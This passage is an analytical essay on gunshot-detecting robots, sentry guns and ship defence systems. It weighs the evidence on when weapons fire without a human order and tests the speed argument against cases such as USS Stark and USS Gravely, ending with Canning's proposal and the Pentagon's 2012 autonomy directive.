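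The REDOWL robot had four microphones, two of them an inch apart to imitate human hearing. Its software treated the first wave to arrive as the true sound and discarded later waves as echoes, according to Electronic Design's *They Only Get One Shot* (2006). The robot then pointed a laser at the source so that troops could shoot back. Discarding the later waves works if the first one came straight from the gun, but if a building blocks the direct path, the first wave has already been bent or reflected.

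REDOWL located the source of 94 percent of shots in a field trial for the Army's Rapid Equipping Force at a rifle and trapshooting range. Testers fired more than 150 rounds from pistols, M-16s and AK-47s at distances of over 100 metres. This is a good result for a prototype, but a shooting range is probably much easier than the crowded streets the developers intended it for. McHale does not report how close the laser had to come for a shot to count as located, or how often the robot reacted to noises other than gunshots.

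StrategyPage (2007), a military news site, reported that some developers wanted to replace the laser with a machine gun, but that the US Army "isn't ready yet for an armed robot that will fire on its own". The site cites no official or document for the claim about the Army, so it is better evidence of how observers read the Army's attitude than of a formal decision. It also mentions that REDOWL would point at any gunshot in the area. If the robot had carried a machine gun and fired without a person's approval, it could have killed American soldiers who were returning fire.

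REDOWL reached field testing, but no combat use appears in the accounts from 2005 to 2007. Soldiers did use PackBots in Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly to look into dangerous places before entering, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

### A patent that allowed for automatic fire

Foster-Miller, another American robot company, applied for a patent on a robot similar to the armed REDOWL. Schmidt, Mangolds and colleagues (2009), in *Gunshot detection stabilized turret robot*, cite the iRobot and Boston University machine as earlier work. They had found that their company's robots often came under fire in hostile places. Driving away while keeping a weapon pointed at the attacker gave the operator too much to do.

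The inventors designed a turret that turns toward the origin of a shot and stays on it while the robot moves. A gunshot detector locates the shot, other sensors measure where the robot is and which way the turret faces, and a computer keeps correcting the aim. The inventors expected this to free the operator to act "more as a commander than a driver or gunner", and to let one person run several robots. According to the patent application, the robot can fire on the source of the sound "automatically or under the control of an operator".

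Foster-Miller was granted the patent on 14 June 2016, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Mads Schmidt*. The main claim in the granted text of *Gunshot detection stabilized turret robot* covers a robot whose weapon fires on a signal from the operator's control unit. This narrowing is weak evidence about policy, because applicants often narrow a claim to get past earlier inventions. A patent also lets its owner stop others from copying the invention, but it doesn't limit what the owner may build.

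The broader wording of the 2009 application shows that engineers considered automatic return fire at a gunshot a modest extra step once the turret could aim. It does not show that anyone made a robot that fired by itself, since patent applicants routinely list every variant they can think of. Foster-Miller already had an armed robot, but a human operator fired its weapon.

### Gunslinger and the convoy trucks

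The US Navy's weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, went further than REDOWL by linking gunshot sensors to a machine gun in its Gunslinger programme, which served both sailors and Marines. In the prototype that The Register described in 2008, microphones on a Humvee picked up the crack and thump of passing bullets and directed infrared sensors to detect hot gas from a muzzle. A powered mount then swung a medium machine gun toward the spot. An operator inside the vehicle watched the gun camera's picture and decided whether to fire.

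The plan was to develop Gunslinger in stages. Later versions would work while the vehicle was moving and carry heavier weapons, and the operator might sit somewhere else. The last version would fit on an unmanned ground vehicle. The Register summed this up as removing all the people, meaning the people on board. A human elsewhere could still decide when the vehicle fires.

The Office of Naval Research (2008) described a demonstration on the Potomac River on 20 November that year. Sailors in a Gunslinger Humvee used its sensors to locate hostile fire and "automatically move the weapon in the direction of the fire". A gunner operated the gun from a control panel in the back seat. The demonstration also included an 11-metre unmanned boat with a Gunslinger weapon. The office said the boat could carry out surveillance and engagement missions by remote control or "semi-autonomously", but did not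 explain whether semi-autonomous operation included firing. In the demonstration, sailors at a control station on land directed the vehicles to observe and attack.

The Engineer's *Sentri acts on brain's impulses* calls Gunslinger a robotic truck that can identify gunshots and return fire, and mentions no gunner. The Office of Naval Research, which helped run the programme, described the crew's jobs in detail, so its account is more reliable on this point. The Engineer is more useful on the software, which police in Chicago and Los Angeles County were using to turn street cameras toward gunshots. The same listening technology could evidently direct a camera or a machine gun, and connecting it to a gun did not by itself determine whether a person or the machine would fire.

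George Solhan, an Office of Naval Research official, told Fein of Defense Daily that the Navy had demonstrated some Gunslinger technologies in Iraq. The programme then led to the Gunslinger Package for Advanced Convoy Security, a system for supply trucks in Afghanistan that combined Boomerang, an acoustic detector already widely used, with a remote weapon station called CROWS II. *Sniper Finder Rushed To Afghanistan* (2010) reports that the detector marked the shooter's position on a map and directed the weapon station toward it. The crew could then view the possible target through the station's camera and share the picture with a command post, partly to avoid killing civilians.

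By then the package had completed 1,500 miles of testing in Nevada, and officials expected the first units to reach Afghanistan that September. Two years later, 50 Marines and sailors took a two-week course on it at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, a few months before they were due to deploy. Its main benefit was that gunners no longer had to stand exposed behind the weapon. The lead technician at the training site said it "puts the [machine gunners] inside the cabin of the truck" (Bego, 2012, *Marines prepare to use new defense system in Afghanistan*). Both articles were written before the deployments they mention, so they are good evidence of testing and training but don't show how the system performed in combat.

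In all the detailed accounts, Gunslinger had a human in the loop, but the gun was already pointing at the computer's chosen target when the gunner first looked. Under fire, that could encourage the gunner to accept that target too readily, which is the automation bias that worried Sharkey. This arrangement could also improve the decision, since a gunner behind armour with a magnified picture can probably judge a target better than an exposed soldier shooting toward a sound.

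### Detectors in the field

Most counter-sniper equipment issued to troops has been much simpler. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had received over 60,000 sniper detectors by 2010, according to StrategyPage's *Serenity To Silence Snipers* (2015). One model weighed under 200 grams and sat on a soldier's shoulder. It calculated the direction of a shot in a tenth of a second and showed it on a small screen, leaving the response to the soldier. The Army also deployed larger acoustic sensors in Iraq to locate mortars. According to Acoustics Today (2019), these effectively shut down insurgents' mortar fire.

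StrategyPage reports that some snipers adapted by firing only when sure of a hit, then ducking and moving at once. An automatic gun aimed at where the sound came from might therefore shoot at an empty window, or at whoever came to it next.

Serenity is one of these sensors, although some descriptions make it sound like a weapon. It combines Firefly's microphones with cameras and can hang from a tethered balloon above a base. According to the U.S. Army's *Serenity payload detects hostile fire* (2014), when the system detects an attack, it sends the shooter's coordinates to the base's operations centre. It can also direct the attention of a soldier at a remote gun, the Containerized Weapon System, to the threat. The Army calls this "autonomous cueing", but the soldier still operates the weapon.

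In both StrategyPage's and the Army's accounts of Serenity, a person fires the gun. StrategyPage treats the gun turret as part of Serenity and describes software that points both camera and gun at the source, "enabling the human operator to immediately open fire". The Army, whose engineers developed the system, describes the sensors and the gun as separate products that work together.

The Army sent Firefly to Afghanistan in May 2012 and had sent Serenity to the Middle East by December 2014. Armies sometimes send prototypes to war, and in Fox News' *Army tests new acoustic threat detection system*, a contractor said Serenity was in "the late prototyping stage" and was not an official programme of record, meaning one with its own settled place in the Army's plans and budget.

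In March 2024, *Logos Technologies Supplying Hostile Fire Detection Systems to U.S. Army* (Macey, 2024) reported a five-year, $19.4 million contract to supply, maintain and operate Serenity for American forces under Africa Command. Logos said Serenity could locate heavy weapons fire and explosions up to 10 kilometres away, with fewer false alarms than detectors that use one kind of sensor. The company proposed using it to direct a wide-area camera toward a mortar team and follow the team's movements, and the article does not mention a gun.

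In May 2026, a soldier in Texas was also watching the screen of a remote weapon station to detect people crossing the border illegally, according to a photograph caption from the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon). The department has also publicised a new fire control system called Gunslinger, an unrelated Army project for shooting down small drones. The November 2026 microphone network locates gunshots and has no weapon.

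Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks, may be the closest thing in service to a machine that both locates an attacker and fires automatically. SIPRI notes that it can calculate where a rocket came from and destroy the rocket in flight. Trophy fires automatically at the rocket but gives the shooter's position to the crew. The vehicle thus has both an automatic weapon and the shooter's location, and it doesn't return fire automatically mainly because of a decision not to connect the two.

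### Sentry guns that can engage people

A sentry gun looks for people with ordinary and infrared cameras, without waiting for a shot, and recognises them mainly by heat and movement. SIPRI thought "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" might be a more accurate name for the three models in its data set, because in practice they kept watch and handed over to a person once they detected someone.

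| Sentry gun | Can it fire at people by itself? | Reported use | Who fires in reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 (South Korea, 2006) | Disputed; the maker denied it | Trials in South Korea, experimental use in Iraq and Afghanistan; retired by 2017 | An operator, with a commander also present |
| Sentry Tech (Israel, 2007) | Reportedly not | Israel's border with Gaza | An operator |
| Super aEgis II (South Korea, 2010) | Yes, in two of its three modes | Air bases and infrastructure in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | An operator, after entering a password |

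The argument over whether the SGR-A1 can fire without an order began almost as soon as Samsung's defence company built it. The gun can detect intruders, call out a warning and recognise raised hands as surrender. Velez-Green (2015) collects the evidence on autonomous firing in *The South Korean Sentry*. In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to mean that the robot was able to decide. One word is weak evidence for that, particularly as the engineer may simply have been explaining the design.

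A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research is better evidence because it directly attributes an autonomous function to the gun. Several news organisations have repeated the claim, but Samsung rejected it. The company insisted in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire" at what they detect. Velez-Green, who favours automatic sentries on this border, observes that the bad publicity would make it hard for Samsung or the South Korean government to admit to such a mode. The denials are less convincing for that reason, but they could still be true.

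Like the maker, Firlej and Taeihagh say the gun does not fire by itself, but other writers dispute this. Samsung quite possibly sold the gun with software that could fire it, but with that function locked. Writers disagree less about how the gun was actually used. SIPRI reports that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander, and that the operator spoke to the intruder before deciding whether to shoot.

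It is also unclear whether the SGR-A1 was ever deployed in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between the two Koreas. SIPRI states that the army never fielded it there, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone. But Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, reports that the army placed armed robots at a guard post on the zone's southern side for a trial. One of SIPRI's own footnotes also cites a newspaper article headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". The armistice is a reason to doubt that the robots were deployed, but reports that they were are stronger evidence. The army probably held a trial and never adopted the gun for the whole border.

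Technical failure may have mattered as much as law or ethics. South Korea halted a plan to replace some border guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test that ended in 2007. According to Dunnigan's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), the sensors were not reliable enough to detect refugees or North Korean soldiers trying to cross. Defense One's *South Korea to Add Robots-on-Rails and AI Surveillance to DMZ Border* (2021) describes a later project as a surveillance system, with cameras that move along rails to look for movement and software that analyses the pictures.

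The Super aEgis II can fire without a human command. It carries a heavy machine gun and can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to run the whole sequence by itself, from detection and a spoken warning to firing. Army Guide's product listing, *Super aEgis II Robot*, still includes "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety". Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave it three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password and order the shot. In the second, the gun acts while an operator supervises and can override it. In the third, it acts without supervision.

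DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the mode that requires an operator's order to fire. This is the main evidence of how the guns are used, but it comes from a company with an interest in reassuring the public, not from the Qatari or Emirati armed forces. SIPRI took the statement from a 2015 BBC article, so customers could have changed the setting since. StrategyPage (2020) reports that people had entered the prohibited zones around exported guns a few times, and that it was unclear whether a gun in automatic mode had ever fired at anyone. It adds that DODAAM can modify most of the safety features for customers who want automatic fire.

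A sentry gun restricted to certain places would still need to tell civilians from soldiers, which SIPRI found such guns could not do. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers dealt with this by programming the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy, reasoning that civilians do not go there. The refugees whom South Korea's sensors failed to detect contradict that assumption fairly directly. DODAAM was reportedly working on software to recognise uniforms, but this would not help with someone in uniform trying to surrender.

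Israel's Sentry Tech is the clearest case of a gun that leaves the decision to fire to a human. Rafael built it to protect the border with Gaza, where the army installed the guns in small fortified posts along the fence. When the cameras detect someone in the surveillance zone, the system alerts an operator, who takes control and can speak to the person through the gun's audio equipment, watch the reaction and decide whether to fire. SIPRI describes no other way of engaging a target, so the gun keeps a human in the loop by design, while the Super aEgis II does so only if its owner selects that mode.

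## Why speed is the main argument for automatic fire

According to Kunstmann, the US Navy justifies automatic guns by arguing that people are too slow to deal with a threat that is "seconds from impact". A ship's crew may have less than 90 seconds between first detecting a low-flying missile and its impact. The operator of an Israeli Sentry Tech gun, by contrast, has time to speak to an intruder before deciding whether to shoot.

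The strongest form of the argument is that a defensive weapon is useful only if it fires in time. Before a person can order the shot, someone has to notice the threat, identify it, decide what to do and pass on the decision. If that takes longer than the threat allows, requiring a person to order each shot in effect forbids defending the ship. Holding fire would not spare anyone, because the missile has nobody aboard, and it would put the ship's crew at risk.

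The argument for automatic fire is sound if people are too slow to respond to the threat. Whether they are depends on how long each kind of threat stays in view and how long people take to respond.

### How much time a missile leaves

A missile that skims the sea stays behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect it is roughly

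*d* = 4.12 × (√*a* + √*m*),

where *a* is the height of the antenna and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. The constant allows for the slight bending of radio waves in air. With an antenna 15 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, *d* is about 25 kilometres.

If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it arrives 84 seconds after it crosses the horizon. A supersonic missile at 850 metres per second takes 30 seconds. The slower speed is realistic for the Red Sea, since Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the cruise missiles of Yemen's Houthi movement at around 1,100 kilometres per hour, or 306 metres per second.

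The slower missile crosses the gun's range of about 1.5 kilometres in 5 seconds, and the faster one in under 2. The gun has to open fire before the missile comes within range, because its rounds need about 1.4 seconds to travel 1.5 kilometres. To meet the slower missile at that distance, it must fire when the missile is 1.9 kilometres away, which is close to the 2 kilometres at which a Phalanx typically starts shooting. For the faster missile, it must fire at 2.7 kilometres. Each further second of delay means 75 fewer rounds fired and brings the slower missile 300 metres closer, or the faster one 850 metres.

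The 84 and 30 seconds are upper limits because they assume the radar detects the missile as soon as it appears. In May 1987 the US Navy tested two ships against simulated attacks by Exocets, French anti-ship missiles. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the ships' sensors sometimes lost track of the incoming missile.

The best public evidence of how fast crews decide comes from officers who have done it. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, from an American television programme of early 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a Houthi ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason*, said his crew was proficient enough to act in that time. Cooper's figure is the time available, not a measured reaction time, but these crews were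 shooting down missiles.

An alert crew that detects a single subsonic missile at the horizon has time to order the shot, because a 15-second decision would take less than a fifth of the time before the missile arrives. The crew could approve the engagement while the missile is still 20 kilometres away and let the computer choose when to fire.

In the Phalanx's manual mode, however, the operator has to respond to the computer's recommendation near the end of the sequence, when there is perhaps a second or two to spare. Speed is a very strong argument against requiring a person's approval that late, but a much weaker one against human approval in general.

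### How much time a mortar shell leaves

A mortar shell travels in a high arc, so it stays in the air longer than its short range might suggest. Without air resistance, its flight time is

*T* = √(2*R* tan *θ* / *g*),

where *R* is the distance to the target, *θ* the angle at which the shell leaves the barrel and *g* the acceleration of gravity. An 81-millimetre mortar, a common infantry weapon, fires at 45 degrees or more and reaches about 5.6 kilometres. At 45 degrees tan *θ* is 1, which gives the shortest flight. A steeper angle or air resistance would lengthen it.

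The table subtracts the captain's 9 to 15 seconds from each warning time. For the shells, the warning time is the whole flight.

| Threat | Warning time | Left after a 9-second decision | Left after a 15-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, seen at 25 km | 84 s | 75 s | 69 s |
| Missile at 850 m/s, seen at 25 km | 30 s | 21 s | 15 s |
| Mortar shell from 5.6 km | 34 s | 25 s | 19 s |
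| Mortar shell from 2 km | 20 s | 11 s | 5 s |
| Mortar shell from 1 km | 14 s | 5 s | None |

A radar also needs time to predict where a shell will land, and the gun needs time to hit it. If those steps take ten seconds in total, a crew that takes nine seconds to decide barely has time to approve a shot at a shell fired from 2 kilometres away, and not enough time for one fired from 1 kilometre.

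American crews seem to have approved shots at mortar shells anyway. The US Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* describes "a human operator certifying the target", which fits Brabenec's account of the training at Fort Sill. Perhaps C-RAM crews decide faster than a ship's captain, since their main question is whether a friendly aircraft is in the way. They may also be too late for some of the closest shots. The Army evidently thought the gun worth having even with human approval required, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that requiring approval means no defence.

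The approval takes time, both to make the decision and to pass it on. In another account of C-RAM training, the US Army lists communication between the gun crew and the engagement cell among the hardest parts of the course.

### Many threats at once

An attacker can also use up the crew's time by sending several weapons at once. A captain who takes 9 to 15 seconds over each missile, one at a time, can decide on five to nine subsonic missiles in 84 seconds, or two or three supersonic ones in 30 seconds. These figures exclude the time the ship's weapons need to fire.

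A single mortar can overload a crew. An 81-millimetre mortar can fire 30 rounds a minute for two minutes. At a range of 2 kilometres, each shell is in the air for about 20 seconds, so ten could be in flight at once. No one could examine ten tracks separately in 20 seconds.

Automatic fire would remove the delay at the operator's console, but the gun can still engage only one target at a time. The National Research Council judged the Phalanx ineffective inside 500 metres. A subsonic missile takes 3.3 seconds to reach that distance from 1.5 kilometres, which is long enough for about one burst. Two missiles arriving together could therefore overwhelm one gun, whether it fires automatically or on command. About seven to ten bursts of two to three seconds would empty the magazine.

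Even a gun that could fire at every shell would probably miss some. The US Army says C-RAM has a better than 80 percent chance of destroying a mortar shell, but doesn't give the data behind the figure. If the chance were exactly 80 percent for each shell and independent of the others, the gun would destroy all the shells in an attack of ten only about 11 percent of the time.

Saturation is a better argument for automating longer-range defences, which can have several interceptors in the air at once. A person could also approve firing at a whole group of incoming missiles with one command. That would keep some human judgement about the particular attack, though the person would know less about each missile.

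There is little combat evidence on saturation attacks. In early 2024 the retired Navy captain Jan van Tol told Ziezulewicz that it "remains to be seen" how crews would handle coordinated salvos, since destroyers had mostly faced one or two targets at a time. The Houthis attacked American warships 170 times in the 15 months to January 2025, according to Defense One (2025). That total does not show how many weapons arrived together or whether human approval slowed the defence.

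### USS *Stark*, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocets in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew did not use the ship's Phalanx. The US Navy (2018) released a redacted copy of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, which he completed less than a month after the attack. Its chronology, in approximate local times, follows.

| Time | Event |
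|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain learns that an Iraqi aircraft is flying south and tells the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence, to watch it closely |
| 20:50 | The technician who operates the Phalanx goes to the toilet |
| 20:58 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to send a warning by radio, and the tactical officer says "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody in the combat centre notices |
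| 21:07 | The aircraft fires its first missile; a lookout reports a bright light, which the crew first identifies as something on the surface; the tactical officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | The aircraft fires again; the crew sends two radio warnings and arms the launchers for chaff, a radar decoy |
| 21:09 | The lookout calls out an incoming missile; the first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

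The human delays in this account are much longer than anyone's reaction time. The tactical officer noticed the turn about two minutes after it happened. A sailor took about 45 seconds to arm the chaff launchers. The officer who was supposed to control the weapons first had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair. The lookout's last warning reached the bridge and a sailor relaying messages in the combat centre, but it never reached the tactical officer.

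The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters three days later that the crew had only a few seconds to react after a lookout saw the missile. He also said the Phalanx was being switched from manual to automatic when the missile struck, as the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported. The investigation found that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack and that nobody had even put it in manual mode. The investigation's findings are more reliable because Sharp's team compared witnesses' testimony with recorded radio traffic, while the captain had been in his cabin until about the moment of impact.

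The crew had more time than Brindel suggested. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the first launch at 22.5 nautical miles (42 kilometres). A missile flying at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in about 2 minutes 20 seconds, which fits the chronology. The crew also had four minutes after the aircraft turned toward them and about an hour after it was first reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the ship could have defended itself if the crew had used its combat system properly.

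The attack on the *Stark* is therefore a poor example of a missile too fast for people to respond to. It still supports automatic fire, because people can fail to use even an adequate warning, while a gun already in automatic mode can fire without its operator in the room.

It is uncertain whether automatic fire would have saved the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute says the Phalanx "might have countered both missiles" if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned side-on. The missiles came from near the edge of the gun's field of fire. The gun had been intermittently failing one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March.

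Somebody also has to switch on automatic mode. Brindel said he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Iraqi aircraft, which the Americans treated as friendly, flew over American warships every day. The captain could therefore make the decision that mattered hours before any missile appeared.

Three days earlier, another crew had handled a similar approach well. When an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS *Coontz*, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the aircraft, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The fighter never turned toward the ship. The crew did not have to stop a missile, but their response shows that a prepared crew could act in time.

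### USS *Gravely*, 2024

An incident involving the destroyer USS *Gravely* was much closer to the situation that the speed argument describes. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, announced that the Houthis had fired one anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea at about 11:30 p.m. on 30 January, and that the *Gravely* had shot it down without injuries or damage. The announcement did not name the weapon the ship had used, but a senior defence official confirmed to Ziezulewicz that it was the Phalanx and that the missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship.

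Officials said in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* (2024) that destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would reach the ship in about 43 seconds from eight miles away, but in 6 seconds from one nautical mile.

In *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, Lendon quotes a slightly shorter estimate from Carl Schuster, a retired Navy captain. Schuster thought the missile was travelling at about 600 miles per hour and was 4 seconds from impact when a burst of 2 to 3 seconds destroyed it. At that speed the missile would cover a mile in 6 seconds, so the two figures agree if the gun opened fire at about a mile.

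Officials have not explained why the ship's longer-range weapons did not stop the missile. Van Tol suggested that it might have flown too low for the crew to detect it early, or that other weapons might have missed. If the crew detected the missile late, automatic fire may have been the only defence that could work. But if they had been tracking it for a minute and had already missed once, someone had time to authorise the gun.

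It is unclear from public accounts whether the Phalanx was in automatic or manual mode. The case is good evidence that a gun can save a ship in the last few seconds, but it only suggests that the gun has to fire without a human command.

Intercepting a missile that late is also dangerous. Schuster estimated that about 2 percent of the debris from a subsonic missile might reach the ship, but that up to 70 percent of the debris from a supersonic or ballistic missile would probably hit it. Navies therefore have good reason to stop missiles farther out, where people also have more time to decide.

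### Slow drones and early warning

Drones often give defenders much more time than missiles do. At an assumed speed of 50 metres per second, a drone flying 5 metres above the sea would need more than eight minutes to reach the ship from the radar horizon. It would take 30 seconds to cover the last 1.5 kilometres, as long as the supersonic missile needs for its whole approach. A crew would usually have time to defend against one such drone even if it had to command each shot. But small drones can be hard to detect, and attackers can launch them from nearby. The same drone would arrive in a minute from 3 kilometres away.

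Better sensors can also give a crew more time to respond. Doubling the height of the ship's antenna to 30 metres would move the horizon out to 32 kilometres, adding only 22 seconds against a subsonic missile. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle see the same missile 400 kilometres away, more than 20 minutes before impact. An American radar aircraft gave the *Stark* its first warning of the Iraqi fighter, when the fighter was about 200 nautical miles away.

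A missile's speed alone is a poor guide to how much time people have to respond. Cooper put Houthi ballistic missiles at about 3,000 miles per hour (1,340 metres per second), much faster than the supersonic missile in the table. Yet Smith's crew detected them when they were still one to two minutes away, presumably because they fly high and so come over the horizon sooner.

Crews sometimes know that an attack is likely before anyone launches a missile. Officers in Rev's transcript say that Houthi surveillance drones in the Red Sea tended to appear 5 or 10 minutes before an attack. Before an attack on USS *Stockdale*, sailors used analysis from a shore base at least three times to adjust their radar and tactics, Defense One reports. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) describes how Navy specialists studied each engagement and updated destroyers'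 software to better detect and defeat Houthi weapons.

This kind of warning gives a captain time to clear friendly aircraft from the area, send the crew to their stations and decide whether to switch the gun to automatic for the next half hour, although it doesn't lengthen the last five seconds of a missile's flight. Using automatic fire for a short period against a known threat is easier to justify than leaving the gun on automatic throughout a patrol.

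Machines can also react quickly without firing. The Associated Press's *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reports that, according to officials, a Phalanx should sound an alarm when its radar tracks something, even in manual mode. If the *Stark*'s gun had been in that mode, an alarm might have alerted the crew. *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) reports that by May 2008, C-RAM had given over 1,500 local warnings in Iraq and intercepted at least 100 rockets and mortar rounds. These numbers don't show whether warnings or interceptions were more successful, since many bases had alarms but no guns. A false alarm only sends people to shelter unnecessarily, while a gun that fires by mistake may kill someone.

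### Why speed is not enough

Time pressure makes delay costly. It does not make the machine any better at telling an attack from something harmless. Let *p* be the probability that an object which passes the gun's tests really is an attacking weapon. Let *H* be the harm that firing at once prevents, compared with waiting for a person, and *W* the harm of shooting something harmless that a person would have spared. Automatic fire does better on average when

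*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

A faster threat raises *H* and leaves *p* unchanged. For automatic fire to be the better choice, *p* has to be above 50 percent if a mistaken shot would be as harmful as a delayed one, and above 90 percent if it would be nine times as harmful. Against a slow drone that a person has time to judge, *H* is close to zero, so even a small risk of mistakes would favour waiting. *W* is also smaller than it looks if a rushed operator would approve most of the mistakes anyway.

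*p* can vary greatly on a single evening, as it did in the Gulf in 1987. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 missions like the one against the *Stark* in the previous nine months and had hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. A rule to fire at any such aircraft that came near would almost always have been wrong. But an object a few metres above the water, heading for the hull at 300 metres per second, was very probably a missile. The crew expected the fighter to pass 4 nautical miles away, well outside the Phalanx's range, so a gun on automatic could have fired at the missiles without firing at the aircraft.

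## The view that machines may fire at incoming weapons but not at people

Some people who accept automatic fire at missiles, shells and drones want a person to order every shot at a human being. Known practice mostly stays within that limit. Ships' guns sometimes fire at missiles by themselves, while the operators of sentry guns reportedly decide whether to shoot an intruder. American policy comes close to this view, but the Pentagon can allow automatic fire at people if senior officials approve the weapon.

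### Why the target matters

In the inequality above, *W*, the harm of a mistaken shot, is usually small for a gun that fires at shells, because firing at a harmless falling object wastes ammunition and scatters fragments. *W* is very large for a gun that fires at people, because a mistaken shot will probably kill someone, so such a gun would have to be right far more often.

The harm of waiting, *H*, is also usually smaller. Someone running at 5 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is long enough for an operator to look, call out a warning and decide. A person who is already shooting leaves the operator much less time, and advocates of automatic return fire begin their argument with that case.

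Firing at an object also requires less judgment than firing at a person. Lundgren and Wood argue that restricting a weapon to vehicles, missiles and other platforms "greatly alters (and simplifies)" the moral and legal questions. They see good reasons to treat such weapons separately, but only when designers build them exclusively for one class of target. That condition matters because many guns can hit both objects and people.

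### Canning's proposal

John Canning was an engineer at the US Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, that ran the Gunslinger programme. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006), he proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men".

Canning was concerned with cost as well as ethics. To avoid killing someone by accident, the military kept an operator in charge of firing each armed robot, so a force with hundreds of robots would need hundreds of operators. Canning called this a "performance- and cost-killer". He thought robots that attacked only weapons could work without an operator and might avoid some of the political and legal objections. He meant his proposal to let armies use armed robots in large numbers, which goes well beyond last-ditch defence.

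A robot built on this plan would use radar and cameras to search for weapons. When it recognised one, it would warn the person using it, and might drive that person away with non-lethal force, such as a heat beam called Active Denial. It would then destroy the weapon. If the military wanted to attack a person, for example to disable an enemy's command structure, a remote operator would take control. A setting that Canning called "Dial-a-Level" would switch the robot between these two modes. The robot would also record its sensor data, in case an enemy tricked it into killing someone it shouldn't.

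The plan handles surrender in an attractive way. A machine that targets people has to recognise raised hands or a white flag, whereas Canning's robot would only have to detect that someone had put the weapon down and moved away. An enemy could survive by abandoning the weapon. But a machine using the heat beam would still be applying force to people on its own, so even the gentle part of the plan breaks the rule in the slogan.

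The Register (2007) pointed out a larger gap in this view, since a robot could decide by itself to shoot at a rifle and count the death of the person holding it as collateral damage. At a range of 400 metres, an aiming error of one milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, moves a bullet 40 centimetres off target, nearly the width of a person's shoulders. At such distances, a gun that aims at a rifle is in effect aiming at the person holding it.

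Canning quoted a US Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that troops could often target either the gun or the individual holding it, and that "legally there's no difference". Canning took this to show that his robots would obey a stricter rule than the law required. But it also weakens his proposal, because if shooting at the gun and shooting at the gunman are legally the same act, a robot that fires at the gun without a human command avoids little of the legal problem of firing at the person. Burton's point also holds only if the gun is a military objective, which a shopkeeper's rifle may not be.

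Canning listed five precedents to show that the law already accepted such weapons: an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, the CAPTOR mine, the automatic mode of the Navy's Aegis air defence system, the Phalanx and the Patriot missile battery. He wrote that each of them targets the bow or the arrow but not the archer. He compared this distinction to the one between anti-personnel mines, which most countries have given up, and anti-tank mines, which cause less dispute. Canning attributed the dispute over mines mainly to old ones staying lethal for decades, which is a different objection from the one about targeting people.

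In one slide, he recommends that a robot under attack should "kill the source" of incoming fire, since the attacker has already shown hostile intent. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his slides. If the source means the weapon, the rifle problem arises again. If it means the shooter, the robot would be an automatic counter-sniper gun, which his rule forbids.

### The 2012 directive

The official American rule closest to Canning's is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) let a weapon select and engage targets by itself, without special approval from the top of the department, if it met these conditions:

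- A human supervised it.
- It selected targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".
- It defended a base with people in it, or the crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft that carried it.
- It was there to intercept attacks that were either "time-critical" or so large that they could saturate the defence.

The Phalanx and C-RAM easily meet these conditions. The last condition makes the argument from speed part of policy, since it limits the permission to attacks that people may be too slow to respond to.

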